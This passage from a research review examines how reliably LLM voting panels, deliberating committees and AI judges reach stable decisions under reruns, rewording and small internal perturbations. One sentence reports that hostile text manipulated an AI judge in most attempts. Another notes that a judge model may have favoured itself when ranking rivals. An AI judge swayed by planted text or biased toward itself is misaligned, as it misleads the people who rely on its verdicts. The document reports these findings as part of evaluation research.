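Suppose each of K advisers is right with probability p and wrong with probability q = 1 − p. As the panel grows, the chance of a wrong majority shrinks roughly as (2√(pq))^K, while the chance of a nearly unanimous panel shrinks roughly as p^K. The two rates are equal when p = 4q, or p = 0.8. Below that accuracy, visible dissent eventually becomes more likely than a correct majority. Sasahara and colleagues find that this first happens with six advisers at an accuracy of 0.6, 14 at 0.7 and 32 at 0.75. It never happens at an accuracy of 0.8 or above.

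A panel can be divided and still be right, so the crossing point doesn't mark where it becomes unreliable. The majority also keeps improving beyond that point, so reaching it isn't a reason to stop adding members. But the majority is less likely to be right when the vote is close. If each adviser is right 70% of the time, the majority in a panel of 14 is right 93.8% of the time on average, but only 84.5% of the time after an 8–6 vote.

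The vote split also helps predict whether a second run will agree with the first. Suppose five independent members are each right 70% of the time and vote afresh in each run. A second run contradicts the first in 37% of cases after a 3–2 vote and in 17% after a 5–0 vote. These figures apply only to questions with a correct answer. Sasahara and colleagues exclude questions such as whether a policy is fair, which limits how far the theorem applies to the choice between a buyout and a levee.

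### Averaged scores and sets of answers

Some committees average their members' scores instead of counting votes. Soloff, Barber and Willett (2023), in *Bagging Provides Assumption-free Stability*, prove how steady averages can be in a related setting. Bagging trains the same algorithm on many random samples of a dataset and averages the resulting predictions. If the dataset has n examples and each sample contains a share p of them, dropping one example at random moves the averaged prediction by more than ε in at most a share δ of cases, where approximately:

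δ × ε² = (1 ÷ n) × p ÷ (1 − p)

The formula omits a constant factor. The result holds for any algorithm whose predictions stay within a fixed range, even a very erratic one, because each example is used to train only some of the models. If each sample contains half the data, half of the models are trained without the dropped example.

A committee whose members all read the same file lacks this protection, because a rewording reaches them all. The closest equivalent would be to give each member a different wording, so that an unlucky phrase affects only one. The theorem covers changes to training data, not changes to prompts.

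Soloff, Barber and Willett (2024) point out in *Building a stable classifier with the inflated argmax* that stable averages do not ensure a stable decision. If the buyout scores only 0.001 higher than the levee, a tiny change in the scores can reverse the choice. Greedy decoding has the same weakness when the two most likely tokens have nearly equal probabilities.

Their remedy is to return more than one answer when the scores are nearly tied. The rule, which they call the inflated argmax, includes every option that a shift of less than ε in the scores could put ahead by at least ε/√2. When only two options are in contention, the rule returns both if their scores differ by less than ε/√2. Soloff and colleagues prove that any two sets of scores less than ε apart give answers that share at least one option.

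The flood committee's mean preferences in the earlier example were 0.44 for the buyout, 0.36 for the levee and 0.20 for the wetland. If ε is 0.15, the rule returns both the buyout and the levee, because their gap of 0.08 is less than 0.106. If a rerun swaps the two leading scores, the rule still returns the same pair, whereas choosing the top score would recommend the buyout in the first run and the levee in the second.

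The rule also works for votes. One switched vote among five moves the vote shares by a distance of 0.28, so ε must be slightly larger than that to protect against it. The panel then reports both options after a 3–2 vote, which one switch could reverse, and one option after a 4–1 or 5–0 vote.

Soloff and colleagues tested the method on a dataset of clothing photographs, with 60,000 training images and ten categories. For each of 10,000 test images, they checked how often removing one training image produced an answer with nothing in common with the original. The worst case shows how the two steps work together:

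| Method | Correct single answer | Average number of answers | Worst-case rate of contradictory answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| One model, top score | 87.9% | 1.000 | 100% |
| One model, inflated argmax | 87.3% | 1.015 | 100% |
| Averaged models, top score | 89.3% | 1.000 | 96.6% |
| Averaged models, inflated argmax | 88.6% | 1.018 | 0% |

Averaging made contradictions much rarer across the test images, but eliminating them took both steps. *Stabilizing black-box model selection with the inflated argmax* (2024) similarly concludes that guaranteeing stability when choosing between statistical models requires a new selection rule.

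The guarantee is modest, since an answer of "buyout or levee" counts as consistent with "levee or wetland". A rule that always returned every option would satisfy it too. Soloff and colleagues also prove that, among rules that always include the top-scoring option and treat all options alike, theirs returns a single answer as often as possible. A county still needs someone to choose between the options when the committee is nearly tied.

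### Discussion as averaging

The oldest models of discussion treat it as repeated averaging. In the DeGroot model, each member's new opinion is a weighted average of everyone's current opinions. If x_i(t) is member i's support for the buyout in round t, on a scale from 0 to 1, then:

x_i(t + 1) = sum over j of w_ij × x_j(t)

The weights w_ij are never negative, and each member's weights add up to 1. The Friedkin–Johnsen model also pulls each member back toward its first opinion. With s between 0 and 1:

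x_i(t + 1) = s × (weighted average of current opinions) + (1 − s) × x_i(0)

Now compare two runs with the same weights but slightly different first opinions. Let e_i(t) be the gap between member i in one run and the same member in the other. Subtracting one DeGroot equation from the other gives:

e_i(t + 1) = sum over j of w_ij × e_j(t)

The largest gap between matching members never grows, because each new gap is an average of the old ones and an average cannot exceed its largest term. In the Friedkin–Johnsen model, each new gap is an average of current and initial gaps, so no gap can exceed the largest initial gap.

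The gap between committee means can still grow. Suppose a rewording changes one member's opinion by 0.10 and leaves the other four unchanged, so the means differ by 0.02. If the others gradually adopt that member's view, the means end up 0.10 apart. Averaging allows at most this fivefold growth when only one of five members differs initially. If the rewording instead shifts two members by 0.10 in opposite directions, the gap between means starts at zero and can still reach 0.10.

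This affects how to interpret the divergence slope λ, which uses committee means. Suppose one member's opinion stays fixed and each of the others moves 5% of the way toward it every round. If the runs differ only in that member's first opinion, λ is about +0.046 for rounds 3 to 20, even with exact replay, because the difference spreads to the other members without being amplified. Reporting the largest gap between matching members alongside λ would distinguish spreading from amplification.

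Averaging could amplify differences if the weights depended on the members' opinions. In the Hegselmann–Krause model, members average only with those whose opinions are close to their own. If two members listen to each other only when they are within 0.20, then members starting at 0.40 and 0.59 both move to 0.495, while members starting at 0.40 and 0.61 stay where they are. A difference of 0.02 in the second member's starting opinion grows to 0.115 after one round. A committee of language models might behave this way if its members dismissed arguments that seemed too far from their own.

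### Hidden anchors

Plain averaging also predicts that no member's support for an option will ever exceed the highest support any member gave it at the start. Pokharel and Dantu (2026) found in *Hidden Anchors in Multi-Agent LLM Deliberation* that language models often exceed this limit. In one run, support for the correct diagnosis rose from 0.60 to 0.93, above every member's starting value.

They explain this by giving each member a hidden anchor, an opinion toward which it keeps moving whatever the others write. With one neighbour per member, the model is:

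new opinion = old opinion − α × (old opinion − neighbour's opinion) − β × (old opinion − anchor)

α measures the neighbour's pull and β measures the anchor's pull. When β is zero, the update rule is DeGroot averaging. The rule is a version of the Friedkin–Johnsen model if the anchor is the member's own first opinion.

To test the model, Pokharel and Dantu gave committees ten diagnosis cases from a benchmark with 42 possible diseases. Each committee had three copies of one language model arranged in a ring, so that every member read one neighbour's previous answer. Members ranked five diseases, assigned probabilities and revised their answers over five rounds. Pokharel and Dantu tested three language models on each case with three random seeds, for a total of 90 runs.

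The anchor model fitted the data better than both averaging models for all three language models, as expected, since it has more adjustable parameters. In a fairer test, the parameters were estimated from two runs of a case and used to predict the third. In the results below, R² is 1 for perfect predictions of the changes between rounds and 0 for predictions no better than always predicting the average change.

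| Model | R² with hidden anchors | R² with DeGroot | R² with Friedkin–Johnsen | Cases best predicted by hidden anchors |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-70B | 0.44 | 0.05 | 0.04 | 8 of 10 |
| Qwen3-32B | 0.08 | 0.10 | 0.10 | 7 of 10 |
| gpt-oss-20b | −0.94 | 0.13 | 0.12 | 2 of 10 |

Only Llama's results clearly support hidden anchors. Llama's support for the correct diagnosis also rose more than 0.10 above the highest initial value in 77% of runs, compared with 23% for Qwen and 27% for gpt-oss. The estimated pull of the anchor was similar in all three models, at 0.34 to 0.36, but its position differed, and for Llama it was usually far from the initial opinions.

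Pokharel and Dantu acknowledge that the positive result comes from one model and one task. They inferred the anchors from the stated probabilities and did not look for them inside the language models. Even the simpler averaging equations predicted little of what happened in new runs, so none of the three equations is a good general description of these discussions.

Hidden anchors let opinions leave their initial range, but they do not amplify small differences. If two runs have the same anchors, the anchors cancel when one equation is subtracted from the other:

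new gap = (1 − α − β) × old gap + α × neighbour's old gap

If α + β is at most 1, the largest gap shrinks by at least a fraction β each round. With β at 0.34, at most about an eighth of it remains after five rounds. Fixed anchors therefore bring two nearby runs closer together, even when they move both far from where they started.

Differences between runs can grow if the rewording moves the members' anchors. If it changes their first answers by 0.02 but their anchors by 0.20, the two runs will drift apart until they differ by up to 0.20, ten times the initial gap. The growth stops there because the runs are approaching two different resting points. Gaps could also grow if α and β are so large that members overshoot their targets every round. Pokharel and Dantu tried to test whether anchors move during a discussion, but five rounds gave them too little data to tell.

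### Feedback and tipping points

A small difference can decide the whole outcome when members respond to a majority by strengthening it. Okawa (2026), in *Emergence of Biased Consensus in Multi-Agent LLM Debates*, describes this with a model that physicists developed for magnets. Members choose between two options, counted as +1 and −1, and m is the average of their choices. An even split gives an m of 0 and a unanimous vote gives +1 or −1. The model is called mean-field because each member responds to the average of the others. In simplified form:

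m(t + 1) = tanh(g × m(t) + h)

The function tanh keeps the result between −1 and 1 and leaves small numbers almost unchanged. The term h is a built-in preference for one option. The feedback gain g is the strength of conformity, multiplied by the number of other members each one reads and divided by the temperature.

When there is no built-in preference and m is small, each round multiplies m by about g. If g is 0.5, a lead of 0.01 halves every round and disappears. If g is 2, the lead roughly doubles at first, to 0.02, 0.04 and 0.08, and passes 0.9 in the eighth round. It settles at 0.96, with about 98% of members on the same side. A committee that starts at −0.01 settles at −0.96, so an initial difference of 0.02 between two committees grows to 1.92, close to the maximum of 2.

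Any gain above 1 creates two stable outcomes with a tipping point between them. A small push near that point determines which one the committee reaches, but a push elsewhere has little effect. When a committee with a gain of 2 is near 0.96, each round reduces a small disturbance to about a sixth of its size. A strong built-in preference leaves only one stable outcome, which at this gain happens when h exceeds about 0.53. Amplification in this model therefore requires both a gain above 1 and a starting position near the tipping point.

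The threshold is sharp only in very large groups. In a committee of five, switching one vote changes m by 0.4, and randomness in individual answers can push the group past the tipping point in either direction. Okawa therefore predicts that small committees change behaviour gradually. The model also tracks only the members' choices, so it leaves out their arguments, which a slight change in wording might affect first.

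Okawa tested 11 language models on simple two-option tasks and found the predicted pattern. At low temperatures, even a weak bias toward one option grew into near-unanimous agreement within a few rounds, while higher temperatures suppressed it. In a more realistic task, ten copies of GPT-4.1 Nano recommended investments. At low temperatures, they quickly converged on portfolios dominated by US assets.

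Models varied widely in how much they conformed. In Okawa's estimates from a task about gender stereotypes, DeepSeek conformed the most, while the GPT models had negative conformity values, meaning they tended to move away from the others' choices. Mixing models weakened the final consensus, as the equation predicts, because members with different response curves do not all tip at the same point.

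These experiments measured how far committees moved toward a consensus, not how far apart two nearly identical runs ended. A strongly biased committee may be perfectly repeatable, reaching the same unfair decision every time. Instability is most likely when the bias is weak and the options are nearly tied.

The model also suggests that lowering the temperature makes each member's answer more repeatable but raises the feedback gain, so a discussion can become more sensitive to a small initial difference. A developer who lowers the temperature to stabilize a committee could therefore get identical reruns but a recommendation that depends more on the wording of the file.

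Experiments with exact replay could help distinguish these explanations. Under averaging with fixed weights, the largest gap between matching members should never exceed its initial value. If the wording has moved hidden anchors, the gap should level off at the distance between the anchors. Feedback with a gain above 1 should drive some pairs of runs to opposite outcomes. Shimao and colleagues measured growing distances between committee means, which are compatible with all three explanations.

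## Experiments on panels that vote without discussion

A voting panel has no discussion to amplify small differences, so it can be unstable only if its members are. Researchers have tested single models with repeated runs and reworded prompts far more often than they have tested panels, and the single-model results are the baseline for judging whether a panel is more stable.

### One model answering alone

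In November 2026, Google DeepMind released Humanity's First Exam, which tests whether models can answer easy questions correctly every time. The questions cover grade-school arithmetic, reading comprehension and simple logic. Rojas (2026), in *An AI reliability test scored one chatbot at over 92 percent*, reports that the top twelve models each answered between 99.3% and 100% of the questions correctly at least once in repeated tries. When only questions answered correctly on every try counted, the best score, by OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra, was just over 92%. Since the models could answer almost every question, nearly all of the shortfall came from inconsistent answers. Models are unlikely to be more consistent on contested policy choices than on grade-school arithmetic.

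Rewording is harder to study, because a change in the score may come from the marking rather than the model. In *Flaw or Artifact?*, Hua, Tang and colleagues (2025) tested seven models on six benchmarks, each in 12 wordings, using greedy decoding, and marked the results in two ways. Traditional methods either compare the model's probabilities for the listed options or search its reply for an answer in a fixed format. In the second approach, another language model judged whether the reply meant the same as the correct answer. On a set of science questions, the accuracy of Google's Gemma 2 ranged from 25% to 90% across the 12 wordings under a traditional method, with a standard deviation of 28 percentage points. When a language model did the marking, the standard deviation was half a percentage point.

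Hua and colleagues conclude that much of the reported sensitivity to wording is an artifact of rigid marking. Their evidence supports this for average scores, but individual answers were less consistent. Human annotators marked the replies to 50 questions from each benchmark under all 12 wordings. On 73% of the questions, the replies were either all right or all wrong. That share was 88% for short factual questions but only 52% for graduate-level science.

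A user who rewords a question once faces a risk lower than 27%. The annotators' agreement statistic implies that two randomly chosen wordings would differ in correctness on at most about 9% of the questions. However, this includes only changes between right and wrong answers. If the correct answer was the buyout, a rewording that changed the answer from the levee to the wetland would not count.

### One judge, many reruns

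AI judges resemble policy committees more than exam-takers do, because they compare options instead of recalling a fact. In the pilot test described earlier, Ayyagari used Gemini 2.5 Pro at temperature 0 to compare answers from two smaller Gemini models. Verdicts differed between two reruns on an average of 6.4% of the prompts, but the same model won overall in every run. In a second pilot, reversing the order of the two answers hardly affected how often verdicts changed between reruns.

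Ayyagari then had four judges compare ten models' answers to the prompts from two benchmarks, Arena-Hard and AlpacaEval 2, with those of an older GPT-4 model. Each judge repeated every comparison ten times, and Ayyagari ranked the ten models after each run.

| Judge | Verdicts that differ between two reruns, Arena-Hard | Verdicts that differ between two reruns, AlpacaEval 2 | Pairs of reruns with a different top five |
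|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 0.13% | 0.24% | 36–56% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 3.57% | not completed | 53% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 4.94% | 5.29% | 0% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 5.16% | 9.71% | 38% |

Claude Haiku almost never changed a verdict, but its list of the five best models often changed because two candidates were nearly tied for fifth place. Gemini changed its verdicts nearly 40 times as often on Arena-Hard, yet its top five never changed. A small amount of noise can therefore affect a ranking more than a larger amount if the candidates are closer together.

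Haiku's reruns disagreed on 2.9% of prompts in the pilot, about 20 times its rate in the larger experiment. The pilot compared two models from the same family, which may have produced more close calls, but Ayyagari also changed the verdict format between the two tests. A judge's rate on one task is therefore a poor guide to its rate on another. All four judges ran on one cloud platform, so the rates may differ on other platforms.

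Yagubyan found more instability by choosing hard comparisons. The test had 29 tasks in ten categories, each with two good answers of similar quality. GPT-4o mini and GPT-4.1 mini judged every pair 50 times at the default temperature. The flip rate averaged 13.6% overall, 2.9% on the steadier 14 tasks and 23.6% on the other 15. When the same judges scored the answers separately on a ten-point scale, the average gap between the two answers was less than 0.4 points, so many of the unstable verdicts were choices between answers that the judge rated almost equally.

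Lowering the temperature to 0 reduced the average flip rate to 2.8% for GPT-4o mini and 7.9% for GPT-4.1 mini. Yagubyan shuffled the order of the two answers between trials, and the order had a statistically significant effect on the verdict on 24 of the 29 tasks. Part of the original 13.6% flip rate therefore reflects sensitivity to order rather than poor repeatability.

Some graders are much more consistent. *Explain Your Code* (2026) describes an AI examiner for programming students, whose grading model scored 50 exam transcripts five more times each. The repeated scores for a transcript had a standard deviation of 1.7 points, and for 44 of the 50 transcripts, all five scores were within 5 points of one another. About 98% of the variation in scores came from differences between exams rather than between reruns. That share is higher when students vary more in ability, and a one-point difference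 could still change the result for a student at the pass mark. Because the test regraded the same transcripts, it also didn't measure how much a student's score might change in a second exam with different questions and answers.

### Votes by copies of one model

Yagubyan estimated that a judge needs about 11 votes for a reliable verdict by comparing smaller samples of its votes with its own majority over 50 trials. The samples came from those same trials. More votes therefore brought the result closer to the judge's usual preference, whether or not that preference was correct.

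Yang, Hou and Yang (2026), in *When the Judge Changes, So Does the Measurement*, tested whether such votes improve accuracy. Their judges included several sizes of Alibaba's Qwen3 and several versions of MiniMax M2. One of their tests was LLMBar, a set of 419 pairs of answers designed to mislead judges. The smallest model, Qwen3-1.7B, picked the better answer in 46.3% of pairs with one vote, 47.5% with three and 48.2% with five. They sampled these votes at a temperature of 0.7, so repeated votes on the same pair could easily differ.

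The extra votes added so little because they mostly repeated the first. Yang and colleagues measured this with an error correlation, ρ, which is 0 if a judge's repeated votes on the same pair are independent and 1 if they are always all right or all wrong. ρ was between 0.944 and 0.972 for the Qwen3 models and between 0.664 and 0.706 for MiniMax. A formula that included ρ predicted the accuracy of these panels to within two percentage points. Predictions that assumed independent votes were typically off by eight or nine points.

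Yang and colleagues did not measure stability directly, but their correlations can be converted into a measure of it. With only two possible verdicts, and a judge that is right with probability p:

chance that two votes differ = 2 × p × (1 − p) × (1 − ρ)

For the Qwen3 models, this is at most about 3%. So Qwen3-1.7B was highly repeatable, even though it was wrong more than half the time. It was also very sensitive to its input, since reversing the order of the two answers changed 32% of its verdicts. Extra votes in the original order would not have revealed this problem. The MiniMax models were less sensitive, changing 12% to 15% of their verdicts.

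Nee, Zhong and Ni (2026), in *Wavering Oracles*, also found that consistency did not guarantee accuracy in three small models run locally at temperature 0. Each model gave the same answer in three repeated calls on more than 99% of 600 multiple-choice questions, but the models' accuracy was only 65% to 79%. Voting over reruns of such a model changes almost nothing. It helps most when a judge's answers vary between runs but one answer is much more common than the others, as with GPT-4o mini on many of Yagubyan's tasks.

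### Votes over different wordings

A panel can also give each copy of a model a differently worded question. Liu tested this with the 20 equivalent prompts described earlier, all run at temperature 0. When GPT-4o mini sorted questions, two single prompts gave the same label 71% of the time on average. Agreement between majority votes over several prompts was higher, at nearly 90% with five prompts per vote and 95% with ten.

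Part of this improvement comes from drawing every group from the same 20 prompts. If Liu drew the groups at random, two groups of ten would share five prompts on average, and two groups of 20 would be identical and always agree. The result for five prompts is more convincing, since two random groups of that size would share only about one. A stronger test would compare panels with no prompts in common. One person wrote all 20 prompts, so they probably vary less than prompts by several authors would.

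Liu puts the gain in accuracy from voting across ten prompts at about 9%, but warns that voting can also make a wrong answer more consistent. If most wordings of the flood file lead a model to overlook the same legal limit, taking a vote across them will make the mistake more repeatable.

In Liu's second task, the same models graded 1,200 political statements on six levels of truthfulness. The choice of prompt hardly changed the average distance from the correct grade, and Liu concludes that models are steadier when they can rely on factual knowledge. But any two prompts gave the same grade for only 46% to 71% of statements, and the scores looked stable because neighbouring grades received partial credit. A policy committee that must choose either the levee or the buyout has no equivalent of partial credit.

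*Measured or Real?* (2026) gives broader evidence that pooling results across wordings makes a measurement more reliable. Fifteen models answered 2,365 school science questions in 32 set-ups, which varied the wording, the order of the options and the number of worked examples in the prompt. The paper measured how reliably the results identified which questions were difficult for each model. On a scale where 1 is perfectly reliable, a single set-up scored at most 0.65, while the average of all 32 scored at least 0.85 for every model that did better than guessing. Three other benchmarks gave similar results.

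These reliability figures describe a model's pattern of right and wrong answers over thousands of questions. They do not directly measure how often a 32-way vote on one question would change, but they suggest that using several wordings instead of one makes a large difference. For a committee that must decide a single case, varying the wording also lets the user see when different wordings lead to different answers, which rerunning one version would not show.

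### Votes by different models

If different models react to different phrases, a mixed panel would outvote whichever member a rewording misled. The best evidence comes from Weng and colleagues, who compared which verdicts changed when different safety judges read the same reworded policies. For each pair of judges, they calculated the Jaccard index, which is the number of items on which both changed their verdict divided by the number on which at least one did. The index was below 0.20 for every pair and below 0.05 for two pairs.

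Chance alone would produce some overlap. If two judges each changed 8% of their verdicts independently, the index would be about 0.04, so the lowest values are consistent with independent reactions. At that rate, an index of 0.20 would mean the judges shared about four times as many changes as chance predicts.

The judges were also sensitive to different changes. When Weng and colleagues added irrelevant details to the policy, such as version numbers and notes about review committees, GPT-5.4-mini changed 10.5% of its verdicts and Gemini 3 Flash changed 2.5%. But Gemini was more sensitive than GPT-5.4-mini to the equivalent rewrites, after ordinary rerun noise was subtracted.

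Weng and colleagues did not combine the judges into a panel, and low overlap does not guarantee that a panel would be much more stable. Any two of the judges already disagreed on between 12% and 37% of items when they read the same text, and such disagreement produces close votes. If three judges each independently change 8% of their verdicts when someone rewords the policy, and any two disagree on 25% of items beforehand, the panel splits two to one on 37.5% of items before the rewording. The rewording reverses about 14% of the split decisions but only 1.8% of the unanimous ones, so the panel changes 6.5% of its decisions overall. That is only slightly better than the 8% for a single judge, and the benefit would be smaller still if the judges' verdicts changed most often on the items they already disagreed on.

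A stronger single judge may handle rewording as well as a panel does. Weng and colleagues separately tested a larger model, GPT-5.6-sol, and found that equivalent rewrites caused no detectable changes in its verdicts beyond those between identical reruns. Those reruns still changed 6.3% of its verdicts, a rate that repeated voting could reduce.

The choice of models on a panel can matter more than how often the panel runs. Ayyagari listed 15 expected results, such as a newer model beating an older one, and checked them against the rankings. Twelve held in all ten reruns of the main judge, but only eight held for every judge. Gemini 2.5 Pro was the only judge that ranked itself above a rival model, while all three Claude judges ranked the rival higher. This could be self-preference, although the judges may also have differed in how they treated answers cut short by a length limit. Yagubyan's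 two judges, both from the same company, reached different majority verdicts on seven of 29 tasks. A mixed panel makes the result less dependent on any one judge, but a county with a different set of five models might still get a different recommendation.

Different models also share many errors. Nee and colleagues analysed the answers of seven models from five companies to 555 multiple-choice questions. The average correlation between two models' errors was 0.285, which they converted into an equivalent number of independent models:

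effective number = N ÷ [1 + (N − 1) × average error correlation] = 7 ÷ (1 + 6 × 0.285) = 2.58

The formula treats every pair of models as equally correlated, so it is only a rough guide. The most common answer among the seven models was right on 88.6% of questions, counting ties as errors, while the best single model was right on 95.3%. The weaker models outvoted the best one when it was right more often than they corrected it when it was wrong. Yang and colleagues also found that panels of different models were less accurate than they would have been if their errors were independent.

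Neither result shows that mixed panels are unstable. A panel can be less accurate than its best member and still change its decisions less often, because its result does not depend on how one model responds to a phrase. Nee and colleagues counted each model's answer to only one version of each question, so their data do not show how often rewording would have changed the panel's answer.

Mixed panels have a clearer advantage when someone writes the input to deceive them. Maloyan (2026), in *Evaluating and Improving the Robustness of Large Language Models*, found that hostile text manipulated the most vulnerable judge in 73.8% of attempts and a panel of seven models in 19.3%. Hostile text changes the input's meaning, though, and comparing the panel with the most vulnerable judge makes the panel look better than comparing it with the most resistant one would.

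Some panels combine several models but give the weaker ones less influence. Nee and colleagues weighted each model's vote by its record on other questions, especially those in the same subject. This raised the panel's accuracy from 88.6% to 96.2%, slightly above that of the best model. In *Who Judges the Judge?*, Li, Wang and colleagues (2025) used a pool of ten models to judge summaries and answers based on retrieved documents. For each text, a trained program predicts which judges will agree with human experts, selects the most promising ones and averages their scores, weighted by predicted reliability.

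In two representative tasks, Li and colleagues found that agreement with the experts improved as the panel grew to between five and eight members, then declined slightly in larger panels. They also tested slightly varied prompts, but the panel's membership changes from text to text, so its performance may not carry over to a fixed panel. The main measure is how closely the panel's ranking of many texts matches the experts' ranking, and this match can stay close even when individual scores change.

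Both weighting methods need cases with known answers or expert ratings to set each member's weight. A county choosing between a levee and a buyout rarely has enough comparable cases, so it would probably have to give each member an equal vote or set the weights by judgement.

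## Experiments on deliberating committees that can be replayed exactly

The members of a voting panel can't react to one another, so rewording the input affects the decision only through each member's own answer. In a deliberating committee, the effect can also spread through the messages members exchange. Repeated runs on a commercial service can separate the average effect of a rewording from random variation, but they can't show where in a particular discussion the change began.

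Exact replay removes random variation. Once a rerun has matched the original token for token, a single pair of runs is enough to prove that a change altered the outcome, and comparing the transcripts shows the first token at which they differ.

### What exact replay requires

To replay a discussion exactly, experimenters need to run the model on a computer they control. For the hosted part of their study, Shimao and colleagues used one NVIDIA L4 graphics chip, greedy decoding, a single process, fixed random seeds and software settings that make the chip's calculations repeatable. Under these conditions, every recorded output was identical across reruns of a complete 20-round discussion.

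The guarantee holds only for that set-up. Computers store the numbers inside a model with limited precision, and two common formats, bfloat16 and float16, round them differently. Between 8 and 16, bfloat16 can represent only multiples of 0.0625, so scores of 14.20 and 14.17 both become 14.1875. Float16 has steps of about 0.008 in that range, so the two scores remain different. The top scores in greedy decoding can therefore be exactly tied in one format and clearly different in the other.

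In *Greedy Decoding Is Not Precision-Invariant*, Du, Khan and colleagues (2026) ran the same prompts in both formats on the same hardware. Between 49% and 100% of the outputs differed, depending on the model and the test. The rate was 100% for some versions of Alibaba's Qwen2.5, including the 7-billion-parameter model that Shimao and colleagues ran in bfloat16. An auditor who repeated their experiment in float16 would probably get different discussions, and perhaps different recommendations.

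More precise arithmetic makes a model's answers more repeatable. In *Understanding and Mitigating Numerical Sources of Nondeterminism in LLM Inference*, over 90% of a reasoning model's answers to maths problems diverged between computer set-ups when the software used 16-bit numbers (bfloat16), compared with 2.2% when it used 32-bit numbers.

### Twenty wordings of one policy question

The hosted benchmark has 12 policy scenarios, two each on immigration, health, income support, climate, online speech and AI governance. In one, a national commission has to choose between single-payer health insurance, a public option alongside subsidized private plans, and tightly regulated private insurance. In another, the choice is between maximizing lives, maximizing years of life and holding a lottery designed for equity.

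Each committee had five copies of Qwen2.5-7B, a small model released in 2024. In every round, each member received the scenario, a table of the committee's current positions, and up to 15 earlier arguments (three rounds' worth). A program read each member's scores from a line in a fixed format and allowed one automatic repair if the format was wrong. A full discussion took 100 messages.

Shimao and colleagues ran the committee on all 20 versions of each scenario, for a total of 240 discussions for one committee design. They did not change the members' instructions, the program that reads the replies, or the voting rule.

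The reworded discussions diverged in nearly all the scenarios, and the final recommendation often changed. With three options and 20 versions, fragility can't exceed 0.65, because the most common recommendation must appear at least seven times. A committee that ignored the file and chose at random would have an average fragility of 0.56. The value of 0.60 that Shimao and colleagues use to illustrate the measure is therefore about as bad as choosing at random.

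The choice of scenarios makes high values more likely. Shimao and colleagues designed the options in each scenario to be about equally desirable to society, and near-ties are the easiest decisions to reverse. A committee should be steadier when one option is sound and the other two are clearly bad. The benchmark is therefore better evidence of what can happen on closely balanced questions than of how often committees change their decisions in general.

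The fragility measure also combines rephrasings with format changes. A changed recommendation among the ten versions that keep the original wording would be stronger evidence of sensitivity to small input changes than one among the rephrasings.

### A small difference at the start, or one in every round?

Shimao and colleagues interpret their result as sensitivity to initial conditions, meaning that a small difference at the start grows as the members respond to one another. But each member receives the scenario again in every round. If they receive the reworded version each time, the wording differs throughout the discussion, not only at the start.

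Suppose that one wording of the flood file makes the members slightly more favourable to the levee each time they read it, adding 0.01 to the gap between two discussions in every round. Suppose also that discussion shrinks any existing gap by 10% a round. The gap still grows from 0.027 in round 3 to 0.088 in round 20, so the divergence slope is positive even though the committee does not amplify differences. If the members saw the new wording only in the first round, the gap would shrink from 0.01 to about 0.001 by round 20.

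In an experiment on a single model, Jaca and colleagues repeated their test of slightly altered prompts with a limit on how far back the model could read. With an intermediate window, the changed prompt dropped out of reach after the model had written enough identical text, and the two outputs never diverged. With a large window, the prompt stayed within reach and the outputs diverged after a delay.

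A committee version of this test would use the reworded file in round 1 and the original in the other 19. If the recommendations still changed, the members' messages and recorded positions must have carried the effect of the rewording into later rounds. If the recommendations no longer changed, repeated exposure to the wording would be the better explanation. The committee's answer would depend on the wording of its file in both cases, but the county would need a different remedy for each.

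### Comparing deliberation with a one-shot vote

Some of the fragility comes from the members rather than their discussion. If a rewording changes a member's first judgement, a panel that votes immediately will be fragile too. A one-shot baseline measures this part by having the same model judge the same 20 versions independently, with no messages to read. Under greedy decoding, five copies with the same prompt return the same answer, so their vote is equivalent to a single judgement. Voting can average over different judgements only if the members' prompts differ.

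Suppose the one-shot vote favours the buyout on 17 of the 20 versions of the flood file and the 20-round committee favours it on 12. Fragility rises from 0.15 to 0.40, so the deliberation as a whole added 0.25. With only one scenario, a gap of this size could easily depend on which rewordings the experimenter happened to write, so the comparison needs to cover many scenarios.

Even if the gap were consistent, its cause would be unclear. Members of the 20-round committee read each other's arguments, but they also write 20 times as much, reread the file in every round and have 19 chances to revise their views. A single model that did the same amount of writing, rereading and revising alone might become just as fragile.

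### Pushing the model at a single token

Shimao and Khern-am-nuai, two of the three researchers behind the benchmark, intervened more precisely by changing the model's internal state once, while it was choosing one token, and leaving everything else, including the file, unchanged. Their main experiment used the same 7-billion-parameter model, the health insurance scenario, and a committee of five without assigned roles.

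As a language model processes text, each of its layers updates a list of several thousand numbers. The list that leaves the last layer determines the score of every possible next token. The intervention adds a push to this list at layer 27, near the end of the model:

new state = h + ε × ‖h‖ × v

Here h is the original state, ‖h‖ is its length (the square root of the sum of its squared numbers), v is a direction of length 1, and ε sets the size of the push. An ε of 0.01 means a push 1% as long as the state. Shimao and Khern-am-nuai used seven values of ε from 0.001 to 1, plus zero as a control. They took some directions from the changes that rewording a prompt causes in the internal state and chose others at random.

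A push changes the token only if it closes the token margin, the gap in score between the first and second choice, or lifts some other token above both. For small pushes, the effect on the margin is approximately:

change in margin = ε × ‖h‖ × ‖g‖ × cos θ

The gradient g points in the direction that increases the margin fastest, and θ is the angle between the push and g. Suppose the margin is 0.05, ‖h‖ is 250 and ‖g‖ is 0.02. A push directly against the gradient closes the margin when ε reaches 0.01. But in a space with thousands of dimensions, a random direction is almost at right angles to g, and the absolute value of cos θ is typically only 0.01 or 0.02. If it is 0.015, the push has to be about 67 times as large to close the margin. Random pushes should therefore change a token only if they are large or the margin is tiny.

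To test this, Shimao and Khern-am-nuai selected five messages from the discussion. Among the first ten tokens of each message, they chose the two with the smallest margins, one with a middling margin and one with a large margin. They then pushed the model at each of these tokens and recorded whether the text differed from the original within the next ten. Their totals allow a breakdown by size:

| Size of push (ε) | Low-margin trials in which the text changed | High-margin trials in which the text changed |
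|---|---|---|
| 0 (control) | 0 of 640 | 0 of 320 |
| 0.001 to 0.1 | 142 of 3,200 (4.4%) | 0 of 1,600 |
| 0.3 | 128 of 640 (20%) | 0 of 320 |
| 1 | 334 of 640 (52%) | 0 of 320 |
| Total | 604 of 5,120 (11.8%) | 0 of 2,560 |

High-margin tokens did not change even when the push was as long as the state itself. The overall change rate of 11.8% for low-margin tokens means little on its own because it depends on the mix of push sizes and includes the 640 control trials. Most of the changes came from the two largest pushes, which Shimao and Khern-am-nuai describe as stress tests rather than imitations of ordinary use.

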